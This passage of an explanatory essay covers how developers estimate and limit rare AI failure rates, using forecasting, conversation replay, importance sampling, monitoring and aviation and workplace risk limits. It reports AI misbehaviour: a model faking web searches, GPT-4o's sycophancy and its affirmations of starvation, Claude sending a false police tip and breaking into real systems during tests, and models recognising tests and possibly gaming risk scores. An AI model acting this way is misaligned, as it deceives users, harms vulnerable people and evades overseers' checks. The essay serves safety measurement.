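It is much better to check the flags themselves. A person could read all 1,010 in two or three working days, and the failure rate would then depend on that person's errors and no longer on the grader's false positive rate. (Only one flag in 101 would be real, so the low-prevalence effect would make the reader likely to miss some.)

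Failures that the grader misses are harder to count. If it missed 10 failures in a million answers, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged answers would contain 0.1 of them on average. The developer could measure the miss rate on known failures, but those tend to be the obvious ones, as known cases were in the early studies of the blood test for bowel cancer.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

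Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from far fewer answers. One is to measure how close a model comes to failing. A prompt that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer once in 5,000 tries, and that probability carries more information than the refusal does. The forecasting method that Anthropic published in 2025 uses these probabilities in four steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts like those the model will receive after release, for example 1,000 of them.
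2. For each prompt, estimate the probability of a harmful answer, either by asking many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write particular words.
3. Keep the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
4. Draw a line through those ten on a suitable scale and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

The scale comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record floods. If q is the probability for a prompt, the method plots −log(−log q) against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the highest values often fall close to a straight line. The made-up example below shows what such a line implies.

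| Number of prompts | Highest probability of a harmful answer to any of them |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in a million, or 10^−6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000, or 10^−3 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 3%, or 10^−1.5 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 18%, or 10^−0.75 |

Here each tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful answers, but a deployment 100 times larger is forecast to include a prompt that produces one about one time in six.

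The researchers tried this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was about 50-fold, so some of the misses were large. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. This is quick to calculate but understates how many ways a model could give a useful answer.

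A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows when forecasts come out too low. Chance errors tend to push the forecast slightly too high, but it can be far too low if the line bends upward beyond the tested prompts, or if real traffic contains a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacks.

One of their experiments shows how easily a sample can lack such a prompt. A language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. A sample of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the sample contained none, the line described only the ordinary prompts. Drawing the line differently would not have helped if the model's behavior on ordinary prompts is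 a poor predictor of its behavior under attack.

The same thing happened with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low, even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the sample. A developer going from a million test prompts to a billion real ones would have to extrapolate much further.

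Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the riskiest prompts lie closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password game and about threefold on the toxic messages. The largest model they trained this way had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this and didn't find it.

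### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A sample of prompts is less likely to miss something important if it comes from real traffic. In June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, described a way to predict a new model's behavior from old conversations. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to train on their data, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each problem was the forecast of its rate after release. They later ran the same grader on real traffic from the released model to check the forecast.

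The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared replaying conversations with OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate of a problem changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the usual tests did so in 7 (54%). The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

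The 92% comes from only 13 cases, so the true accuracy could be as low as 64%. The researchers also picked out the large changes in hindsight, while a developer preparing a release doesn't know which rates will change. Across all 20 categories for the model GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming the rates wouldn't change. They were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9.

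The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. In a billion replies, the forecast would mean 17,000 cases and the real rate 352,000. Most of the error arose because the software for replaying conversations didn't match the live service. Without the effect of that mismatch, the largest error in any category was about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause.

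Replaying conversations also makes a test harder to detect, whereas models can often tell an artificial test from real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior, the model labeled at least 98.9% of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1% of those from replayed conversations and 5.4% of those from real ones. A model that behaves better when it notices a test would therefore have few cues that a replayed conversation is one.

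Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. An unreleased model can't repeat last month's work on a live database without risking damage. OpenAI had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions, with access to the original files and records of similar actions. A third model comparing pairs of real and simulated records identified the real one only about half the time, so the simulations were fairly convincing.

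Replaying a million conversations gives little information about a failure rate of one in a million. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Their search for new kinds of misbehavior was designed to detect problems that affect at least 0.003% of traffic, so a problem just below that level could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion interactions. The method also can't cover uses that didn't exist when the old conversations took place. And the forecast would look accurate even if the grader always missed some kind of failure, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the later check.

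### Making failures common enough to count

A researcher can find rare failures with fewer trials by altering the model so that it fails more often, then correcting for the change. This method, called *importance sampling*, weights each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write that exact answer, divided by the probability that the altered model would.

Suppose an altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each one then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the original's estimated failure rate is 0.05 in 500 tries, or one in 10,000. Testing the original model directly with 500 tries would have had a 95% chance of finding no failures.

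Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this method to five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. They made each model less likely to refuse by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. With this change, 500 answers per prompt were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000, and in general they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct counting. Their results also show that a single answer per prompt is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

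Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if the altered model doesn't fail in all the ways the original does. Suppose a model reveals a password outright once in a million tries and hides it in a poem ten times in a million. If the altered model only ever reveals it outright, the researcher will estimate one failure in a million when the true figure is eleven, and nothing in the results will show that the poems are missing.

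Reichherzer and colleagues encountered this problem in October 2026. Their method needs two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. For each possible next word, they calculate how much the training changed its probability, then shift the probability in the opposite direction until failures are common. They grade about 1,000 answers from this shifted model. From the probabilities of the failures among them, they work out how fast the failure rate falls as the shift gets smaller, and extrapolate to estimate the rate for the trained model.

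They tested this on versions of Qwen3-8B that write short pieces of code, where a failure was a security flaw. The method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count. In one task, none of the trained model's failures appeared among those of the altered model. Importance sampling gave a rate about 75 times too low, while following the trend gave one 1.3 times too high. Importance sampling was more accurate on the same task for a version of the model from earlier in the training, giving a rate 1.3 times too high when the trend gave one five times too high.

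A method that leaves the model unaltered avoids the problem of unfamiliar failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause, the researchers copy the unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward a failure and drop some of the others, adjusting the answers' statistical weights so that the total probability stays the same. They can reuse the same answers if they later widen their definition of a failure. But for a failure rate of about one in 80,000, estimates from individual runs varied by more than the rate itself, so a developer would have to average many runs.

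| Method | Lowest rates estimated | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | about 1 in 10,000 | five open models, whole answers |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | about 1 in 100,000 | fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, short pieces of code |
| Liu and colleagues | about 1 in 80,000 | a tiny model that writes children's stories |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 in 400 | Llama-3.1-8B, whole answers |
| Parulekar and Liu | 1 in a billion | models of one to four layers, single words or parts of words |

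The last row comes from *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) and shows that extremely low rates can be estimated in principle. But the paper uses toy models, and some of the older methods it compares often estimated the rate as exactly zero. None of the methods in the table has yet reached one in a million for whole answers from a model that people would use.

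More fundamentally, most of these methods estimate how often a model fails on a particular prompt, but the failure rate per interaction also depends on which prompts users send. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a prompt's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. They predicted failure rates for new prompts well by combining their estimates with extreme value theory, but this approach would still miss a rare kind of prompt that was absent from the sample. The methods also need access to a model's internals, which outside testers rarely have for the most capable models.

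### Failures that surface after release

Releasing a model provides the large number of trials that testing can't. At a billion interactions a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million interactions happens about 100 times a day, and a monitor that catches one in ten would find about ten. The developer can limit the harm by releasing the model to 1% of users first. That would reduce the volume to about 10 million interactions a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would occur about ten times a day instead of a thousand. The monitor would still almost certainly have at least one failure to catch each day.

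The developer also has to find out what the monitor misses. Cancer screening programs estimate their own misses by counting *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one. A cancer registry records nearly every diagnosis, including those made outside the program, so the program can check which people with negative results were later diagnosed. Sensitivity is the number of cancers that screening found, divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. The MASAI trial in Sweden calculated its sensitivity figures this way.

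The closest AI equivalent is a failure that the company's monitor missed and somebody discovered later, perhaps through a complaint, a journalist or a second search of old records. The company could calculate sensitivity in the same way, but the figure would be far too high because many AI failures never produce a symptom.

A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how this can happen. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the cases. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

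Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. That was 81 days after the tip was sent, and the police had not known about it until then. Two days later, Anthropic described this and similar cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and judged that those it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

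A woman with an interval cancer eventually falls ill and sees a doctor. In this case, the recipients noticed nothing, and the false tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder if Anthropic hadn't investigated. The model also sent the tip during a test, where Anthropic could read everything it did. If a customer's agent sent a similar tip, Anthropic might never look at the record, and privacy rules might prevent it from looking.

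Searching old records can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. A configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. The search missed a batch of records that staff found in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator. That batch contained the fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.

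Anthropic then searched about 481 million records in two stages. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known cases again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that misses half of all such cases would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like, and a different kind of break-in might be harder to recognize.

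A company could estimate how many failures it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding them, as epidemiologists do when no registry is complete. Suppose a monitor finds 80 failures in a month, user reports reveal 50, and 40 are found by both. The monitor caught 40 of the 50 that users reported, or 80%. If it catches the same share of all failures, there were about 100 in total, and both methods missed about 10. The estimate is too low if the two methods tend to miss the same failures. Both would tend to miss one like the Philadelphia tip, which no user saw and which the police website treated as spam.

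## Do AI failures occur independently, as cases of a disease mostly do?

Unlike an infectious disease, breast cancer in one woman doesn't make it more likely in her neighbor, so the number of new cases in a large country changes little from year to year. AI failures are often linked, because millions of people use the same model. A flaw in the model, or in the software that runs it, can cause thousands of failures on the same day, and an average failure rate doesn't show how many could occur at once.

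### Same average, different worst day

Two hypothetical chatbots each have a billion interactions a day and an average failure rate of one in a million. In the first, each interaction independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The second gets a new release every day. Each release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that makes one interaction in 1,000 fail, and without the fault this chatbot never fails.

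| | Independent failures | Faulty releases |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Typical day | 1,000, give or take 32 | none |
| Typical variation (standard deviation) | 32 | about 32,000 |
| Worst day in three years | about 1,100 | 1 million (a two in three chance) |

The company with faulty releases would also struggle to measure its failure rate. It has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a bad release, and it would then have 365 billion interactions without a failure. If those interactions were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 120 billion. But the company has tried only 365 releases, so it can conclude only that the chance of a bad one is probably below 1 in 120.

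### Inputs that set off the same failure

Some AI failures happen every time a model gets a particular input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on school math problems. ("Five nines" means being right 99.999% of the time.) They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems by changing the names and numbers. They had each model answer every version many times and took the majority answer, which filters out random errors.

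In a problem about juggling, 82% of failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of a Qwen model's failures came from versions with the number 1 for the cups of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly. On one problem, the number 35 accounted for 81% of failures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

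These are the most striking cases. On a problem that Gemini got wrong 2.6% of the time, its failures were spread more evenly. Kim and colleagues also made every number equally likely, whereas real users enter some numbers more often than others. If a popular textbook printed the juggling problem with 2/7 in it, thousands of students could get the same wrong answer on the same evening, and asking again might not help them.

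Asking another company's model may help less than users expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

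Copies of one model are worth even less as a check on each other. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, then n copies are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models never fail on the easy half of a test, and each fails on 50% of the hard half, independently of the other. Each then fails on 25% of all questions. Multiplying these rates predicts that both will fail on 6.25% of questions, but both fail on 12.5%. The objection matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the models have learned the same tendencies, but it doesn't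 help a developer who uses one model to catch another's mistakes, because the two still fail together twice as often as the multiplication predicts.

### An update that reached everyone

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* put ChatGPT's active users at 500 million.

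*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

Early on, the company believed that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The trial with real users had the same weakness, because it also relied largely on what users liked.

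By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, users would send about 10 billion messages in four days, though not all would go to GPT-4o.

A fault that affects fewer interactions can last much longer. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4, 2025. Testing the model itself more thoroughly might not have prevented this, since the bug was in the system that served it.

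### A laboratory threshold and missing letters

Screening programs have had shared failures too. In 2021, people in England who tested positive for COVID-19 at home were supposed to confirm the result with a laboratory PCR test. A private laboratory in Wolverhampton, run by Immensa, set the wrong threshold for a positive result. The UK Health Security Agency's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* found that the laboratory processed 417,000 tests between September 2 and October 12. The agency first estimated that 43,000 of the results were wrongly negative, and later revised this to about 39,000. The laboratory reported about 9,000 positives, so it found fewer than one in five of the infections that other laboratories would have found.

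Local health officials logged the first complaint on September 8, but investigators mainly suspected the home tests. A daily report listed the share of positive results at each laboratory, but the staff who compiled it focused on delays and unusable samples because that share also varied with where the samples came from. UKHSA suspended the laboratory on October 12, almost five weeks after the first complaint.

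The national average barely showed the problem. Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting* notes that the wrong results were around 10% of the laboratory's tests but only 0.3% of all tests in the national program. The problem was much clearer among people with a positive home test. The share of them whose PCR test came back negative rose from 8.3% in late August to 17.7% in early October, and was back to 8.1% the week after the suspension, according to *Study‐design in pandemics*. UKHSA (2022) has since introduced daily monitoring of laboratories and regions.

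A false negative can also harm people who never took the test. *Epidemiological impact of a large number of incorrect negative SARS-CoV-2 test results* (Hounsome, Herr and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the errors led to about 55,000 extra infections in the worst-affected areas. Its central estimates were 680 extra hospital admissions and just over 20 extra deaths, but the uncertainty ranges for both include zero.

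Screening letters can also fail in bulk. In the first half of 2018, 43,220 women in England did not receive invitations to cervical screening, and another 4,508 did not receive their results letters, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of health screening* (2019). A hospital manager noticed the missing invitations. NHS England told the auditors that its national performance figures were unlikely to reveal even omissions this large.

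In a more famous case, the supposed fault was mostly a misunderstanding. In May 2018 the health secretary told Parliament that a computer algorithm had failed and that an estimated 450,000 women had missed their final breast screening. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that the algorithm had worked as designed. A 2013 document said women should get invitations until they turned 71, but the program didn't work that way and nobody had meant to change the policy. About 5,000 women had missed an invitation, mostly because clinic staff had to use two complicated computer systems. Officials contacted about 196,000 women and, according to the review, wrongly told 129,000 of them that they might have missed a screening. An AI company that rushes to warn users about a fault could make the same mistake.

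### When the same people bear the risk

Some shared faults affect people more or less at random. In a Scottish study of AI for breast screening, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an old coding error kept 29% of women's mammograms from reaching the AI. Cancer was about as common among those women as among the rest.

Other faults hit the same people repeatedly. The Claude bug sent some requests to the wrong type of server, and later requests from the same user were likely to go there too. Anthropic later reported that about 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted, although the bug affected only a small share of all requests.

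The harm from a fault can also depend on the user. For most people, GPT-4o's flattery was merely annoying, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them.

An average over all users can hide a high failure rate in a vulnerable group. Suppose that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI has estimated, and that a chatbot answers one in 500 of those messages badly and never fails on any other message. Its average failure rate is then 0.0005 × 0.002, or one in a million messages. But a person who sends 25 messages showing such signs has about a 5% chance of getting at least one bad reply.

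A developer can look for this by measuring the failure rate separately for such conversations. A billion messages would include about 500,000 with signs of suicidal thoughts. If the developer checked 300,000 replies to such messages and found no bad ones, the failure rate in this group would probably be below one in 100,000, by the rule of three. It is difficult to know which groups to check, because a developer can't list every kind of vulnerable user in advance, and identifying them means drawing sensitive conclusions from private conversations.

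Risk can also concentrate on one person when many organizations use the same model. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in 10 billion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance could be as high as one in ten, even though the average error rate is still 10%. Researchers call this problem systemic exclusion, and *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews the research on it.

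### One fix for everyone

Shared causes also make failures easier to correct, because one change to a model can reach every user, whereas a hospital that finds a better treatment still has to treat each patient. OpenAI reduced the sycophancy for hundreds of millions of people by changing one set of instructions on a Sunday night. Kim and colleagues suggest using the inputs that reliably cause failures as extra training data, or adding a safeguard for them, instead of retraining the whole model.

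A serious shared fault is also easier to find before release than scattered independent failures. If a fault makes one interaction in 1,000 fail, a test of 5,000 typical prompts has a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure, compared with 0.5% for a failure rate of one in a million. However, the developer has to recognize the failure, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o weren't designed to detect sycophancy.

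In a *staged release*, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and expands only if nothing looks wrong, which limits the damage from faults that get through testing. If 1% of a billion daily interactions go to a version that fails once in 1,000, it will fail about 10,000 times on the first day. A monitor that catches only one in ten of those failures would still find about 1,000, enough for the developer to notice easily.

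Small changes are much harder to notice. If a new version raised the failure rate from one in a million to two in a million, the same monitor would find about two failures a day instead of one, and the developer might need more than a week to be fairly sure of the difference. This delay is less worrying, because the fault would add only about 1,000 failures a day even across all billion interactions.

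Staged release protects less against faults triggered by later events. A model may behave well for months and fail only after everyone has it, when a news event prompts millions of people to ask the same unusual question or someone publishes a new way around its safety training. Even after a careful release, developers need a way to quickly switch off a feature or block a type of request.

### A limit on how far one fault can spread

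A limit on the average failure rate therefore needs a second limit, on how many interactions one fault can reach before the developer catches and stops it. That number depends on three things:

interactions reached = interactions per day × share of traffic exposed × days until the fault is stopped

The table applies this to a billion interactions a day and a fault that makes one in 1,000 fail.

| Share of traffic exposed | Time until stopped | Interactions reached | Failures |
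|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 days | 4 billion | 4 million |
| 100% | 1 hour | 42 million | 42,000 |
| 1% | 4 days | 40 million | 40,000 |
| 1% | 1 hour | 420,000 | 420 |

Halving the time prevents as many failures as halving the exposed share. A company with good monitoring could therefore expand a release faster than one that relies on complaints and still meet the same limit. The limit has to apply to the number of interactions reached, because nobody knows beforehand what share of them a new fault will spoil. For an agent that can delete files, a cautious developer would assume every action could go wrong.

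A limit on the average failure rate isn't enough, because it doesn't prevent many failures from happening at once. At a billion interactions a day, a limit of one failure in a million allows 365,000 failures a year. The faulty release in the opening example would cause a million failures in a day, almost three years' allowance, and the company would find out only afterwards. A million failures at once can also do more harm than the same number spread over three years. If agents at thousands of companies deleted databases on the same morning, there wouldn't be enough specialists to restore them all.

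Emergency fixes are difficult because a company wants them to reach everyone immediately, but a hurried fix can introduce a new fault. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Restoring an earlier version is usually safer than releasing a new one, since the earlier version has already handled billions of real interactions. But the company has to keep that version ready to run, and the restored version will still have any faults the update was meant to fix.

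## How low should the failure rate per interaction be?

Limiting how far one fault can spread protects against large-scale failures. A developer also needs a limit on the rate of ordinary failures. That limit can't be zero, because no system that answers a billion messages a day will answer all of them well. Regulators of aircraft and dangerous workplaces have set limits of this kind for decades. AI developers can use the regulators' reasoning, but not always their figures, which depend on how much people fly or how many live near a factory.

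### One in a billion flight hours

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, sets stricter limits for worse failures. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers of large aircraft.

| Class of failure | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
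| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde and began as a rough estimate. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that system faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and allowed each kind a hundredth of the total. One in a billion per flight hour is therefore the limit for each kind of failure, not for the whole aircraft.

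The FAA requires more than the calculation. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. A calculated probability of one in a billion also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The same number would be far too lax for a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. Together they fly 90 million hours, so a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 9% chance of ever happening in the fleet. If a chatbot has a billion interactions a day, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per interaction happens about once a day. To keep the chance of such a failure to 9% over a year, the chatbot would need a failure rate of about one in 4 trillion interactions.

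### The risk to one person and the risk of a disaster

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work, including risks to people who live near factories. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, sets limits on the chance that an activity kills a particular person in a given year. HSE normally considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for a member of the public, whatever the benefits. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. HSE calls a risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable".

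Between these lines, a company has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so a precaution that saved ten lives a year would be worth about £10 million a year. If it cost £5 million a year, the company would have to adopt it. If it cost £20 million, the company probably still would, since twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. It could refuse a precaution that cost £10 billion.

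HSE still relies on this framework. In 2025 it was reviewing its guidelines on how inspectors apply ALARP, but it did not intend to change the principles.

Few activities come near the upper limits. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, below even the "broadly acceptable" line. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants, many of them young, faced a higher risk than average.

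HSE has a separate limit for disasters. It considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. This sounds looser than the 1 in 10,000 limit, but it applies to accidents at a site rather than to one person's risk of death. If 10,000 people lived beside a chemical plant and each had a 1 in 10,000 risk, an average of one would die each year. An accident that kills 50 people every 5,000 years kills an average of one person per century. The disaster limit is therefore about 100 times stricter for a town of that size.

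HSE based this limit on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where government ministers had judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. Other regulators have set very different limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable frequency ranged from 1 in a million a year, for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK, to 1 in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. Many regulators do agree on 1 in a million a year for the risk to one person, possibly because they copied one another, but there is no standard figure for disasters that an AI regulator could adopt.

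### From tolerated harms to a failure rate

An AI developer can work backwards from the number of harms it is prepared to tolerate. A failure does harm only if the safeguards miss it and the user then suffers from it, so:

highest tolerable failure rate = harms tolerated per year / (interactions per year × chance that a failure causes harm × share of failures that safeguards miss)

The table is for a chatbot with a billion interactions a day, or 365 billion a year. The minor failure is a set of wrong instructions that wastes an hour of the user's time. The grave failure is medical advice that could lead to a death, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait until morning. All the inputs are assumptions.

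| | Minor failure | Grave failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harms tolerated per year | 10 million | 10 |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share that safeguards miss | 100% | 10% |
| **Highest tolerable failure rate** | **1 in 3,650** | **1 in 3.65 million** |
| Failures per day at that rate | about 274,000 | about 274 |

The developer tolerates a million times as many minor harms as deaths, but the limit on grave failures is only 1,000 times stricter than the limit on minor ones. This is because the limits in the table are based on the assumptions that grave failures seldom kill anyone and that safeguards stop most of them. If one uncaught grave failure in 100 led to a death, the limit would tighten to 1 in 36.5 million. If the safeguards also missed half of these failures, it would be about 1 in 180 million. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 11 million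 trials without a grave failure to show that a chatbot meets the limit in the table, and about 550 million to show that it meets the strictest limit.

The chance that a failure causes harm is probably the hardest input to estimate, because the developer sees bad advice but rarely learns whether the user followed it. A cautious developer would use the high end of the plausible range.

The limit of 1 in 3.65 million covers all failures that could kill someone. If there are 20 kinds of failure, such as wrong doses and missed emergencies, and they share the limit equally, the limit for each is 1 in 73 million. A developer that applied the full limit to each kind could cause 20 times as many deaths as it meant to tolerate. The developer would also need the separate limit on how many interactions one fault can affect.

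### A limit per user and a limit on the total

HSE's limits for individuals don't depend on how many people face the risk. For a chatbot whose users each send 25 messages a week, the table compares HSE's "broadly acceptable" level, a 1 in a million chance of death per year, with a limit of 10 deaths a year in total. Both calculations assume, as before, that safeguards miss 10% of grave failures and that one in 1,000 of those missed leads to a death.

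| Users | Failure rate allowed by the individual limit | Deaths per year at that rate | Failure rate allowed by the total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 130,000 | 1 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 130,000 | 10 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 130,000 | 100 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 130,000 | 1,200 | 1 in 15.6 million |

(The last figure is stricter than 1 in 3.65 million because 1.2 billion users would send over four billion messages a day, and not one billion.)

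The individual limit makes sense from one user's point of view, because a chatbot doesn't become more dangerous to its users when another million people sign up. But 1,200 deaths a year from one company's product would cause a public outcry even if each user's risk was tiny, and the company could afford to prevent many of those deaths.

A limit on total deaths also has a flaw if it applies to each company separately. Under a limit of ten deaths a year, 120 companies with 10 million users each could together cause 1,200 deaths a year, while one company serving the same 1.2 billion people would be allowed only ten. A regulator would have to set the total for the whole industry, or scale each company's share to how much its product is used.

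For small services, the individual limit is stricter than the total limit. With a million users, the total limit would allow each user a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. It therefore makes sense to follow whichever limit is stricter. The individual limit should also protect the people who use the chatbot most. Someone who sends 100 messages a day runs about 28 times the average user's risk, so protecting that person requires a limit about 28 times stricter than one based on average use.

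### From actions to tasks

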